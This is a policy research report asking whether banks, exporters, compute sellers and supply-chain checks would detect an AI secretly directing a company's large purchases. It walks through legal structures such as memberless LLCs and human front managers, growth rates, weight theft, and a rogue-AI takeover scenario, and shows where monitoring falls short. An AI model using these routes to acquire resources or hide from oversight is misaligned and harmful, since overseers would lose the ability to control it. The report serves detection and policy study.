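# Whether financial and procurement monitoring would detect large-scale purchasing directed by an AI

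## What the question asks and who watches purchases

Financial and procurement monitoring consists of the checks that banks, exporters, sellers of computing power and large companies make on payments, orders and trading partners, mostly because laws require them to. Legislators wrote those laws with human wrongdoers in mind, such as drug traffickers depositing cash, governments buying weapons parts and factory owners using forced labour. AI systems can now place orders and pay for them. The question is whether the same checks would reveal an AI buyer, and how much it could acquire before they did.

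This report uses a hypothetical business, the example company, whose purchases are chosen by an AI system. The company is new and registered in an American state. It has an address, a bank account and a manager who signs its contracts but does not choose what it buys. Nobody outside the company knows who owns it or whose plans it carries out. In its first year it spends $1 million, mostly on rented servers and a handful of contractors. It sells software to other businesses, which are happy with it. A few years later it spends $100 million on its own servers, a plot of land, transformers, cooling parts and several hundred contractors. Later still it spends $10 billion on more of the same.

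The example company is engaged in AI-directed acquisition, which is buying or hiring where an AI system, and no human, decides what to buy and why. The principal of a purchase is the person or system on whose behalf the buyer makes it. Here the principal is the AI system, but the bank, the landowner and the server dealer either assume it is a person or have never thought about who it is.

Most purchases by AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as placing orders and paying, with little human direction) are nothing like the example company's. When a customer tells an agent to reorder printer ink, the agent may pick the shop and the brand, but the customer is the principal. He pays with his own card, and his bank verified his identity when he opened the account, so there is a known person to contact if the order turns out to be fraudulent. A harder case falls between these two. An owner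 gives an AI system a budget and a vague aim, and after some months stops reading what it sends him. The account is in his real name, but the AI directs the purchases because he no longer decides anything. A bank that looks up his name will identify the account holder, but he is no longer the principal.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists "unauthorized resource acquisition" among seven warning signs of humans losing control of AI. The term means a system's autonomous efforts to obtain outside resources beyond what it has permission to use. The paper's examples are restricted software interfaces, elevated permissions, human helpers and stolen data. Recruiting helpers overlaps with hiring, but the term otherwise matches large-scale purchasing only loosely. None of the eleven behaviours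 that the paper's summary lists as already documented is a purchase on an open market. The closest is a model copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to external servers. The definition also depends on what the AI system's developer has permitted, which a bank clerk or a seller of electrical transformers has no way of knowing.

### Five stages of detection

"Noticing" a purchase can mean five different things, which normally happen in this order:

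1. Recorded: a bank, seller or shipper keeps a record of the purchase.
2. Flagged: a person or a piece of software picks that record out as odd.
3. Reported: the firm tells an authority about it.
4. Investigated: an official reads the report and starts making inquiries.
5. Traced: the inquiries reach the true principal.

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Recording is the easy part. American banks must keep records of funds transfers of $3,000 or more. *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 regulators dropped a plan to lower the threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers. At $100 million a year, the example company would therefore leave extensive records at its bank. Suppose the bank's software flags one of the payments and an analyst reports it. Her report would be one of about 4.8 million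 filed that year, and perhaps no official would ever open it. If an official did investigate, he might visit the manager, find a real person with real invoices, and close the case. The purchase would then have reached the fourth stage without stopping the AI system from buying more.

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, law enforcement agencies can have thousands of financial institutions search for accounts held by people the agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects financial reports, counts 1,065 such requests in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, covering 6,883 subjects and producing 64,259 positive responses. These numbers suggest that the search is effective, but it has to start with a suspect. An investigator could use it to find out where else the example company's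 manager banks, but not to identify a principal whom nobody suspects.

### The four systems

Suspicious activity reporting is the broadest of the four. A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank or similar firm must send the authorities about a transaction it finds suspicious, if the transaction meets a minimum sum. Bank staff see payments, balances, the account's history and what the customer has told them about its business, but they do not see the goods. The reports go to FinCEN, which, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*, keeps them in a central repository, and 464 federal, state and local agencies can search FinCEN's data. Some firms that handle money do not have to file SARs. Investment advisers, for example, will have no duty to do so until 1 January 2028, because FinCEN postponed the rule by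 two years.

Export-control screening means checking the buyer, destination and use of restricted goods before shipment. In the United States, where advanced AI chips are among the restricted goods, the exporter must do this under rules that for most commercial goods come from the Commerce Department. The exporter sees the order, delivery address and declared use, and compares the names with government lists. If it finds a listed name, a restricted destination or a forbidden use, it must refuse the sale or apply for a licence, and officials learn the facts from the application. An exporter that merely finds an order strange should resolve the doubt before shipping, but unlike a bank it has no general duty to report its suspicion. The system covers goods that leave the country or go to foreign parties, so very little of it applies if the example company keeps its servers in Ohio.

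Identity checks on buyers of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, are the newest and least settled of the four. A company that rents out compute sees the account name, the payment method and the amount of use, but usually much less of what the customer is running. Its checks are a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks have had to make for decades. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. Where no such requirement applies, each provider decides what to ask. A provider may close an account over a failed payment, signs of abuse or a match with a sanctions list, but in most of these cases it reports nothing to any authority.

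Supply-chain due diligence, a company's checks on the conduct and risks of the firms it trades with, is mostly unsuited to detecting an AI's purchases because the buyer examines the seller. Germany and the European Union have passed laws that require very large companies to look for forced labour, environmental damage and similar abuses among their suppliers. Staff use questionnaires, audits and complaints, demand remedies when they find evidence of abuse, and report the results to regulators or publish them. The example company, as a buyer, would send out the questionnaires. Sellers examine their customers too, but chiefly to find out whether they can pay. The exception is suspicious-order monitoring, a supplier's duty to spot and report unusual orders for restricted goods. American distributors of opioids, for instance, must report such orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but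 sellers of transformers or land have no such duty.

### What sets off a bank's report

The thresholds for reporting are low. In December 2026, a bank must report a suspicious transaction if it and any related payments total at least $5,000, and must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000, suspicious or not. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation, gives the $5,000 threshold in a version current to 7 August 2026. eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* gives the $10,000 threshold.

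Both figures are old, and some members of Congress want them raised. The law firm Orrick (2026) described a June 2026 letter in which lawmakers complained that the cash figure had not changed since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, the basis of all these duties, more than 50 years ago, and that the SAR figure had not changed since the 1990s. The regulatory news service MLex reported that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, has said the Treasury's leadership is discussing the thresholds. Neither has changed so far. FinCEN proposed a rule in November 2026, but it concerns only how banks identify the owners of companies, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

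Size alone never produces a SAR. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect one of three things:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise money that does.
- Someone designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act itself.
- The transaction has "no business or apparent lawful purpose", or is out of character for this customer, and the bank has looked at the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

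The bank then has 30 days after first detecting the facts to file its report, or up to 60 if it has no suspect to name, and it may not tell the customer. The example company's first serious server bill exceeds the $5,000 trigger, so the trigger cannot distinguish $1 million of spending from $10 billion, and only the judgement of bank staff or the software they rely on can.

Cash reports are more mechanical and nearly irrelevant to this buyer. They cover only physical transfers of notes and coins; Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions*, a guide for banks, states that cheques and wire transfers do not count. If a roofer deposits $10,500 in banknotes, his bank must file a report within 15 days under eCFR's *Filing of reports*, but a company that wires $10 billion to its suppliers triggers no cash report.

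### Whose name the bank holds

Before a company can make payments it needs an account, and the bank that opens one must ask about the company's beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control it. American banks had no general duty to ask until FinCEN wrote one. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explains that without such a duty, criminals and kleptocrats could use the financial system anonymously. The bureau was mainly worried about shell companies, which have no business of their own but can hold accounts and property. The example company may have begun as a shell. Once it owns a building full of servers, it is no longer one in any ordinary sense, but its owner is no better known.

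FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the federal bank examiners' manual, sets out the bank's duty to identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company and one individual who controls it. At most four people can each own that much, so the bank's file holds at most five names. If nobody does, it holds only the name of the individual who controls the company.

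So a bank can have a named person on file for a company with "no known owner." The example company's bank has recorded and verified the manager's name and done all that the rule requires. The rule does not provide for a principal that is not a natural person. This probably matters more for AI-directed acquisition than any of the dollar figures, because an investigator who follows the paperwork to its end will find a human whether or not a human is in charge.

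The bank also doesn't have to check the company's ownership again just because the company grows. Until February 2026, it had to identify the owners each time the company opened an account. Under an order FinCEN issued that month, banks check once per customer and update the information only when risk or new facts warrant it, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). The rule proposed in November would make this change permanent, with comments due by 19 January 2027. It would also require American owners to be identified by a Social Security number, with no taxpayer number accepted as a substitute. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, from Gayed's investor newsletter (2026), cites FinCEN's estimate that 14,554 institutions open about 5.46 million company accounts a year, assuming 1.5 accounts per institution per working day. WilmerHale's lawyers see little value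 in collecting the same information repeatedly, and they are surely right about ordinary firms. But when the example company goes from $1 million to $100 million, the bank will re-examine its ownership only if the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

The Corporate Transparency Act was going to give investigators a second source by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN. In August 2026 FinCEN ended that requirement for American companies and said it would delete what US persons had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. Several states have asked a court to halt the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Foreign companies still have to report, under narrower terms. Unless the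 states win, an investigator who wants to know who owns the example company will have to go to its bank, because no federal register will have that information.

### Checks built to find something else

None of the four systems exists to find buyers whose principal is unknown. Banks look for the proceeds of crime. Exporters look for forbidden destinations and uses. Sellers of compute, when they check at all, look mainly for named people and firms they may not deal with, and for customers who will not pay. Companies with supply-chain duties look for abuses by their suppliers. The example company earns its money lawfully, ships nothing abroad, is not on any list and treats its contractors decently, so it may not break any rule that these firms have a duty to enforce.

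The SAR rule does cover transactions that are merely out of character for a customer, and it comes closer than anything else in the four systems to flagging this buyer. If a customer told its bank it wrote software and then wires $40 million for land and transformers, the bank may well ask why. But the rule lets the bank accept a reasonable explanation, and the example company has one, because it is building a data centre. If the company gave its bank false information about its owners, it could also commit an offence and give the bank a ground for a report unrelated to where the money came from. Concealment is therefore easier to act on when it involves a lie. It is not obvious how often an AI system would need to lie.

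No one has tested any of these checks against an AI system buying on its own behalf, so the available evidence is indirect. Legal and economic arguments can show what such a buyer could and could not hide, but not how often it would be detected. Field experiments in which researchers and undercover investigators pose as customers with something to conceal come closest to a test, because the experimenters know the truth about every buyer. However, most of them stop once somebody has agreed to open an account or set up a company, long before anyone spends $100 million. Official statistics cover real traffic at full scale, but they include only the reports that firms filed, so they can't show how many more should have been filed. Histories of large purchases by hidden buyers show what happens at the sums that matter most, though only for buyers who were eventually discovered.

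Nearly all of these buyers were also human, so their cases could make purchasing directed by an AI seem either easier or harder to detect than it would be. Investigators often reach a human principal through his past, relatives, debts, expensive tastes or partners who fall out with him. An AI system would give them far fewer such leads. But it needs people to sign leases, take deliveries and pour concrete, and any of them may start to wonder who is giving the orders.

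## Arguments in principle about concealment, growth and legal identity

The argument that AI-directed purchasing would go unnoticed starts from the fact that most sellers care only whether the buyer can pay. A buyer that cannot appear in person could act through any company, because the company's name is enough to sign contracts, hold an account and take delivery.

*Algorithmic Entities*, by the law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018), gives the fullest version of this case. The title refers to companies and other legal bodies whose decisions are made by a program without any human taking part. He argues that a program on its own might extort money online, but it could not lease a building with the proceeds, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheated it, because in law a program is only property. It could pretend to be a human, but that takes fraud, and an invented person always risks discovery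 because business partners expect to meet him sooner or later. Forming a company, by contrast, is legal, and people are used to dealing with a company through whichever employee it sends.

### LoPucki's four steps

LoPucki then argues that governments could neither prevent such companies nor find them.

LoPucki first claims that algorithms can lawfully control companies of nearly every type. This is easiest with an American limited liability company (LLC), because its founders can write most of its operating rules into a private contract, the operating agreement. The rules for corporations seem stricter, since Delaware's statute provides for a board of directors of natural persons. LoPucki read the board as optional and formed a corporation to test that reading. Under its charter, an LLC would manage the corporation in place of a board. Delaware granted the charter, and the state's website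 still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017.

Companies can also move between legal regimes. A company can incorporate in one place and trade in another, and the law of the place where it incorporated still governs its internal affairs. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions and found that all but China and Japan gave companies at least one way to move in and out of their company law. If a state banned algorithms from controlling companies, a company could reincorporate elsewhere without moving its warehouse.

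The third step is that governments cannot tell who controls the companies they charter. Delaware's register held the names of whoever filed the papers, an agent for receiving lawsuits and perhaps one director or officer, along with the address of the main office. None of these people had to know who was behind the company. So many ordinary companies were equally opaque that LoPucki thinks a company with no visible owner would not arouse suspicion.

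Finally, competition for charters blocks reform. Governments sell charters, and in the mid-2000s the sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. Buyers who dislike one government's rules can go to another, so a government that scrutinizes buyers more closely loses income and changes little. LoPucki concluded that regulating algorithmic control was "virtually impossible."

The first two steps of LoPucki's argument hold up well. The last was partly a prediction, which Congress proved wrong within three years. LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill to make American companies disclose their owners had a 1 percent chance of passing, but a version of it became law in January 2021. The law now has very little effect, but that is because of the federal Treasury, which does not compete to sell company charters. The argument also proves less than it seems to, because it concerns company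 law, and most checks on purchases are outside company law. A company that moves its legal home from Delaware to the Cayman Islands faces much the same questions when it opens an account at an American bank.

LoPucki did see one good way to find algorithmic entities, which is to make every company name its beneficial owners by law. A company without any would have to admit it or name a false one, and investigators could then judge whether the named person was plausible. He cites investigators' experience that front men usually confess when the police confront them. But the example company's manager could say only that his instructions come as messages from someone he has never met. An investigator would learn from this that the name in the bank's file is wrong, which is much more than the paperwork shows, but would not learn the right name.

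### A company with nobody in it

LoPucki was building on an idea that another law professor had put forward in 2014. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, restates it as a sequence:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the term for an LLC's owner.
2. He has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. He transfers to the LLC the equipment and intellectual property that belong to the system.
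4. He withdraws.

The result is a company without members, whose governing contract gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The software does not have to be sophisticated. Bayern thinks an automated broker of cloud computing would be enough.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC, and no court would let software carry on in its place. Bayern answers that definitions do not override a statute's operative provisions. New York's section on dissolution describes situations in which a company survives the loss of all its members, and Virginia's statute mentions companies that start with none. But these provisions seem meant to cover a temporary gap, and Scherer may well be right about how a judge would read them. LoPucki also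 called Bayern's reading questionable, although he had every reason to want it to be correct.

Bayern also has a fallback argument, which LoPucki accepts. If an LLC must have a member, two LLCs can each be the other's only member, so neither has a human member. Only one state has to allow this, because the others defer to the state of formation on a company's internal governance. Courts would also rarely learn of such an arrangement, because operating agreements are private and are not filed with the state.

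This dispute has limited bearing on detection. A bank asks a company to name one individual who controls it, and a company with no such person could not truthfully name one. The example company doesn't need Bayern's technique because it has a manager. Bayern made this point in an earlier article, quoted by LoPucki, where he wrote that software can already do quite a lot in law with "a single willing collaborator". Concealment then depends on finding and keeping such people, which is where the opposing case begins.

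### Hiding and growing at the same time

Alexey Turchin's short post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an AI system that has escaped its owners must do three things that interfere with one another: hide, improve itself, and accumulate money, allies and computing power. Large training runs and growing wealth make the system easier to observe, but if it limits them to stay hidden, it falls behind rivals that have no reason to hide. It could alternate between hiding and growing, but that would take longer. Turchin compares such a system to an AI start-up that must also conceal its owners and final goals.

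A reader replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, and that nobody outside the young AI companies Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines knows any details of their runs. Turchin called this a good point, but added that whoever provides the data centres presumably knows the customer.

In one sense the example company's suppliers know their customer, because they know its name, address and manager, and some have met him. Turchin's conflict is severe for an AI system that has to hide its existence, such as one running on stolen computing time. The example company hides only its principal, so it can put up a sign, advertise for electricians and hold a public opening for its data centre. Growth endangers its secret only by bringing in people who might see how it makes decisions.

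By the time the company spends $100 million, several hundred people are involved. Suppose each of them independently has a chance *p* in a given year of working out that no human directs the company and telling somebody who acts on it. With *n* people, the chance that none of them does so that year is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The numbers below are invented to show how strongly this chance depends on *p*.

| People involved | Chance that each one exposes the company in a year | Chance that nobody does |
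|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | below 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 37% |

Every supplier and employee is a possible witness, but whether the company is detected also depends on *p*, which nobody has measured for an AI principal. If *p* is 1 in 100, the company will probably be detected within a year at $100 million. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, it has a fair chance of going undetected for a year at $10 billion.

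The assumption of independence also overstates the chance of detection. If two electricians see similar wiring jobs, whatever satisfied the first will probably satisfy the second. However, the manager, the accountant and the company's lawyer see far more than the average contractor, because they deal with questions that only an owner can answer. Any of them may leave on bad terms. LoPucki noted correctly that a company can be represented in public by a changing series of people without seeming odd, but each time the example company replaces its manager, someone who knows how it receives its instructions leaves to work elsewhere.

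### Starting 10,000 times smaller

A buyer that stays small may escape notice, but to matter much it has to catch up with companies that are already enormous. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund who goes rogue with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's wealth. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) Xu and Shulman write that even if the employee cheats and achieves a yearly growth rate twice the fund's, he needs 13 years to catch up.

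The figure of 13 years is right only on a generous reading of "twice". The time to catch up is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two yearly growth factors:

years = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(employee's growth factor ÷ fund's growth factor)

If the employee's fortune doubles every year relative to the fund's, the ratio is 2 and he needs 13.3 years. But if the fund earns 5 percent a year and he earns 10 percent, the ratio is 1.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.048, and he needs about 198 years. A commenter on the post made the same complaint and got 189 years with a slightly rougher formula.

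The example company's spending grows by a factor of 10,000, from $1 million to $10 billion a year. If it doubles every year, this takes a little over 13 years, and spending is still below $100 million after six. If it grows tenfold every year, this takes four years. Slow growth therefore gives banks and officials plenty of time but little to examine, while fast growth will attract the interest of lenders, journalists and competitors but leave very little time to find out who runs the company.

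Xu and Shulman set up their comparison to object to it. The employee's knowledge of the fund's trading strategies is worth more than the $100 million he takes, and may make him worth closer to 10 percent of the fund than 0.01 percent. Similarly, an escaped AI system's weights are themselves the valuable product. In their example, a company has spent $1 trillion training a model, which escapes and offers its weights to a competitor. They assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition halves the profits, and that the competitor wins 10 to 50 percent of the market. These assumptions make the weights worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to the competitor. Xu and Shulman give an upper figure of $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving. Another commenter doubted that competition would only halve the profits, because two sellers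 can undercut each other until almost no profit is left.

Selling its weights for even the lowest of these figures would spare the AI system 13 years of growth, but the sale would be the hardest transaction in the scenario to conceal. The system would have to find a company willing to pay billions for stolen property, and that company's directors would know the seller was an AI. The payment would be out of keeping with the account's history, and it would be the proceeds of a crime, which banks' monitoring is designed to find. A more careful system could keep its weights and sell its work, much as the example company sells software. Its income would then have an innocent source, but it could grow only as fast as a business.

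Another objection in the comments is that "resources" are a poor measure of power, because a company's assets can be sabotaged, stolen or quietly used for someone else's benefit. An AI system that could do this would not need to buy resources to gain power, so monitoring purchases would be the wrong way to detect it.

### Growth in the open

In Holden Karnofsky's scenario, most of the growth in the number of AI copies would need no concealment. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a workforce 5 to 10 percent the size of the world's working-age population. Companies would keep adding copies because they earn money, and the copies would mostly behave well while their numbers grew.

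Every purchase in this part of the story has a human principal who approves it and profits from it, so none of them is AI-directed acquisition as this report defines it. A bank that found nothing wrong with the payments would be correct. The argument that a hidden buyer must outgrow its rivals is much weaker here, because the rivals' own data centres are full of the AI systems in question.

In Karnofsky's scenario, hidden purchasing happens late and on a small scale. He thinks the AI systems would want some property that humans could not shut down, and that they might recruit human allies to rent servers and acquire land. A "relatively modest amount" of property could house a very large population of AI systems. Since the property would officially belong to humans, he expects that authorities would find it very hard to detect the danger. If he is right about the amount, monitoring would have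 to detect a buyer whose spending is closer to that of the example company in its early years than to $10 billion. He may be too pessimistic about the authorities, though, because the allies would know whom they were working for and so would be much better witnesses than an electrician.

### Who owns a company that no human controls

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner much as the American rule for banks does. Its definition presupposes that there is always a natural person to find.

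Andres Knobel, in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, asks what becomes of the definition when there isn't. Knobel leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, and he separates four situations:

- A human controls the company but uses AI to invent the identity under which he registers it. Knobel compares this to using a nominee, a person who lends his name.
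- A human controls the company, and AI automates the registration. This resembles the old trade in ready-made companies.
- A human registers the company and then lets only AI control it.
- AI both registers the company and controls it.

In the first two situations, the company has a human beneficial owner, and the difficulty is the familiar one of identifying him. A human who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another remains its beneficial owner, since he made the decisions in advance. Knobel sees a new problem only where the AI decides with substantial autonomy, in ways that even its developers cannot predict or control. The founder might then own the company without having any influence over it. In the last situation, the human might not even own the company, for instance if he asked an AI system to make money and it set up the company on its own initiative.

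Knobel proposes adding a test of benefit to those of ownership and control, as Colombia already does by counting the right to receive dividends. Any human who gains from an AI-controlled company, especially financially, would be a beneficial owner, and registers would have to collect details of assets, bank accounts and payments to find that person. This would work well for the owner who started an AI system and stopped reading its messages, because he still collects the profits. The example company would be harder to trace this way, because it pays no dividends and spends what it earns on servers and land. Its manager, contractors and suppliers are the people who gain from it, and calling them all beneficial owners would not help an investigator find the principal. Knobel acknowledges that his proposal assumes humans will go on using AI to their own advantage.

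Three months later, Knobel made a stricter proposal in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an ACAMS Today column for specialists in financial crime. Every company would need at least one human. An official or a licensed professional would confirm in person that this human exists, when the company was formed and whenever its ownership changed. Knobel suspects that companies without humans may already exist, with nobody checking. His rule would prohibit Bayern's memberless LLC and give the courts someone to hold liable. The example company would comply by sending its manager to the in-person check.

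*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes letting AI systems openly run companies called "A-corps", legal entities that could own property, make contracts and go to court. Identifiable humans would own each A-corp, and AI systems would manage it. An act would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The owners would give this certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited powers on to others.

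The proposal deals with two problems that Arbel and colleagues call thin and thick identity. Thin identity means tying each action by an AI system to a responsible human, much as a KYC check ties a payment to a person. The A-corp does this through its registered owners. Thick identity means telling one AI actor from another, which is hard when systems can copy, merge and delete themselves. Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives to solve this second problem. The AI managing an A-corp needs the company's computing power and money to pursue its goals, so it will share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that share control with the wrong systems will run out of resources. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single actor that a fine can deter.

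If sellers had to ask for the certificate, an AI buyer without one would stand out. No current rule achieves this. The article predicts that voluntary adoption will be insufficient and discusses legal mandates. A certificate would still lead investigators only to the human owner. If he had stopped making decisions years ago, he would be liable for the purchases but unable to explain them.

### What ownership registers hold now

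LoPucki's statement that American governments do not know who controls the companies they charter was true in 2018, became partly false in 2024, and is now largely true again. The law firm Morrison Foerster traces the changes in *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto, and the duty to report owners to FinCEN took effect on 1 January 2024 for tens of millions of companies. Court orders suspended the duty the following winter. It came back into force on 18 February 2025, but twelve days later the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against American companies. FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), exempted them that March, and the final rule of August 2026 made the exemption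 permanent.

The remaining duty to report owners applies only to companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state. These companies report only their non-American owners, so one owned entirely by Americans files a report that lists no owners.

The exemption may not last. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026, and according to Sidley they want the court to strike down both the interim and the final rule. They also argue that deleting the data already collected would break federal record-keeping requirements, but it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun to delete it. *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026), a statement from the Oregon Department of Justice, which is leading the case, describes the act as helping police and prosecutors catch money launderers. The act's constitutionality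 is the subject of a separate dispute. A federal appeals court upheld the act in December 2025, and a petition to the Supreme Court was pending as of August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

EU member states still have to record the beneficial owners of companies under a 2015 directive, and the authorities can consult the records. The general public lost access in 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice found that open access violated privacy, so journalists and campaigners now have to show a legitimate interest. The United Kingdom's register of "people with significant control" is free and open to anyone, and in November 2025 the government began requiring the people on it to verify their identity. A British supplier can quickly look up who is registered as controlling a corporate customer, but an American supplier has no comparable register to consult.

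Neither system would identify an AI principal. Under the EU's rules, if nobody qualifies as an owner, the company's senior managers are recorded instead, much as they are on the American bank's form. A British company may declare that nobody meets the tests for significant control, as ordinary companies with many small shareholders do, although it must have at least one human director. Forming a company is also easy in the EU, where member states must let founders set up private limited companies online, according to ACAMS Today. The registers do add a second statement about ownership, which an investigator can compare with the one in the bank's file. A mismatch would show that at least one statement is false, but the comparison wouldn't help if both named the manager.

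### Where the two cases differ on the facts

Argument alone can't decide between the two cases, because they rest on different answers to questions of fact:

- How common are legitimate companies that look like the example company, growing fast, with an owner nobody can name? LoPucki's case needs them to be common enough that one more attracts no attention.
- How often do banks and company-formation firms find out who is behind a customer who would rather not say? Researchers have posed as such customers to find out.
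- How many insiders work out who directs a growing company, and how many of them tell anyone? The nearest evidence comes from human buyers who concealed large purchases.
- How much does an AI system have to own before its holdings matter? If a modest data centre is enough, as Karnofsky believes, the checks have to work on a buyer that looks like thousands of others. If the system has to outgrow the largest companies, they have years in which to work, unless it sells its own weights.
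- What does an investigator do when the manager tells him, truthfully, that he has no idea who sends his instructions? The ownership rules give him no procedure for the case in which there is no further name to find.

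## AI agents as ordinary buyers and the arithmetic of false alarms

A bank can pick out the example company only if its payments differ from those of ordinary businesses. Americans make so many payments that even a rare pattern appears many times a day. Software already places many business orders, so a buyer does not look unusual just because no person placed the order.

### How many payments there are

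The Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* counts American payments by card, by cheque and through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries salaries, direct debits and many supplier payments between bank accounts. Its figures for 2024 are:

| Type of payment | Number | Total value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 187.7 billion | $11.50 trillion | $61 |
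| ACH | 39.7 billion | $104.06 trillion | $2,622 |
| Cheque | 9.2 billion | $24.45 trillion | $2,653 |

The count leaves out wire transfers, which companies use for their largest payments. The example company would probably pay for its land by wire, so even these totals understate the number of other payments made alongside that one.

The ACH network carried 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion in 2025, or nearly 141 million a day, according to *2025 ACH Network Volume and Value* (2026) from Nacha, which governs the network. Businesses sent 8.1 billion of them to other businesses. Nacha's *B2B Payments on ACH Network Increase 10% in Third Quarter* (2025) puts the third-quarter total for these business payments at $16 trillion, or about $7,600 each on average. That is above the $5,000 at which banks must start reporting suspicious transactions, although a few very large payments probably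 raise the average.

At that pace, American businesses pay each other about $64 trillion a year through ACH. The example company's $10 billion would be one dollar in 6,400, and its earlier $100 million one dollar in 640,000. Neither sum would be noticeable in the totals, but banks monitor individual accounts, and a customer spending $10 billion is conspicuous at almost any bank. The totals determine how many false alarms a rule produces. A rule that flagged only one ACH payment in 100,000 would raise about 1,400 alarms a day.

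### Orders that no person typed

For decades, companies have let computers order goods. In electronic data interchange (EDI), one company's system sends an order to another's in a fixed format, for instance when the stock of a part falls below a preset level. By 2004, wholesalers made the great majority of their electronic sales to other businesses through EDI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004*.

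The share of orders that machines place today is harder to estimate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* (2021) found that customers ordered 67.3 percent of American manufacturers' shipments electronically in 2018, nearly $4.0 trillion out of $6.0 trillion. *How much of B2B commerce is digital?*, a page by the software vendor Net Solutions, reproduces the bureau's later table. It gives 67.6 percent for manufacturers in 2023, 35.9 percent for wholesalers and 15.4 percent for retailers. But the bureau counts an order as electronic even if a person wrote it in an email, and it includes shipments between plants of the same company. Two-thirds is therefore an upper limit for manufacturing, and the actual share could be far lower.

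European statistics separate EDI from web sales, but by number of firms rather than value of sales. In Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024), 5.8 percent of EU enterprises received EDI-type orders in 2022. If those firms are mostly large, as seems likely, their share of trade is much higher.

None of these orders is AI-directed, because a person chose the supplier and the reordering rule. But a seller who receives an EDI message cannot tell whether a purchasing manager or an AI system set the rule. A monitor that treated machine-placed orders as suspicious would flag orders from a good part of American manufacturing.

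### What AI agents buy now

Unlike EDI, AI agents can choose the product and the shop. The most widely used shopping agent is Muse, which Meta introduced on 8 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. OpenAI launched Dots for its more expensive subscriptions in September and opened it to customers paying $20 a month on 2 December (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026).

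The best measurements of what such agents buy come from Forter, a fraud-prevention company that sees completed orders at the shops it serves. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts an order only if the agent handled it from finding the product to paying. Between 26 and 30 November 2026, agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network as in the previous year's peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases shoppers made directly. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports, using Forter's data, that Muse placed 53 percent of agent orders in the week of Black Friday.

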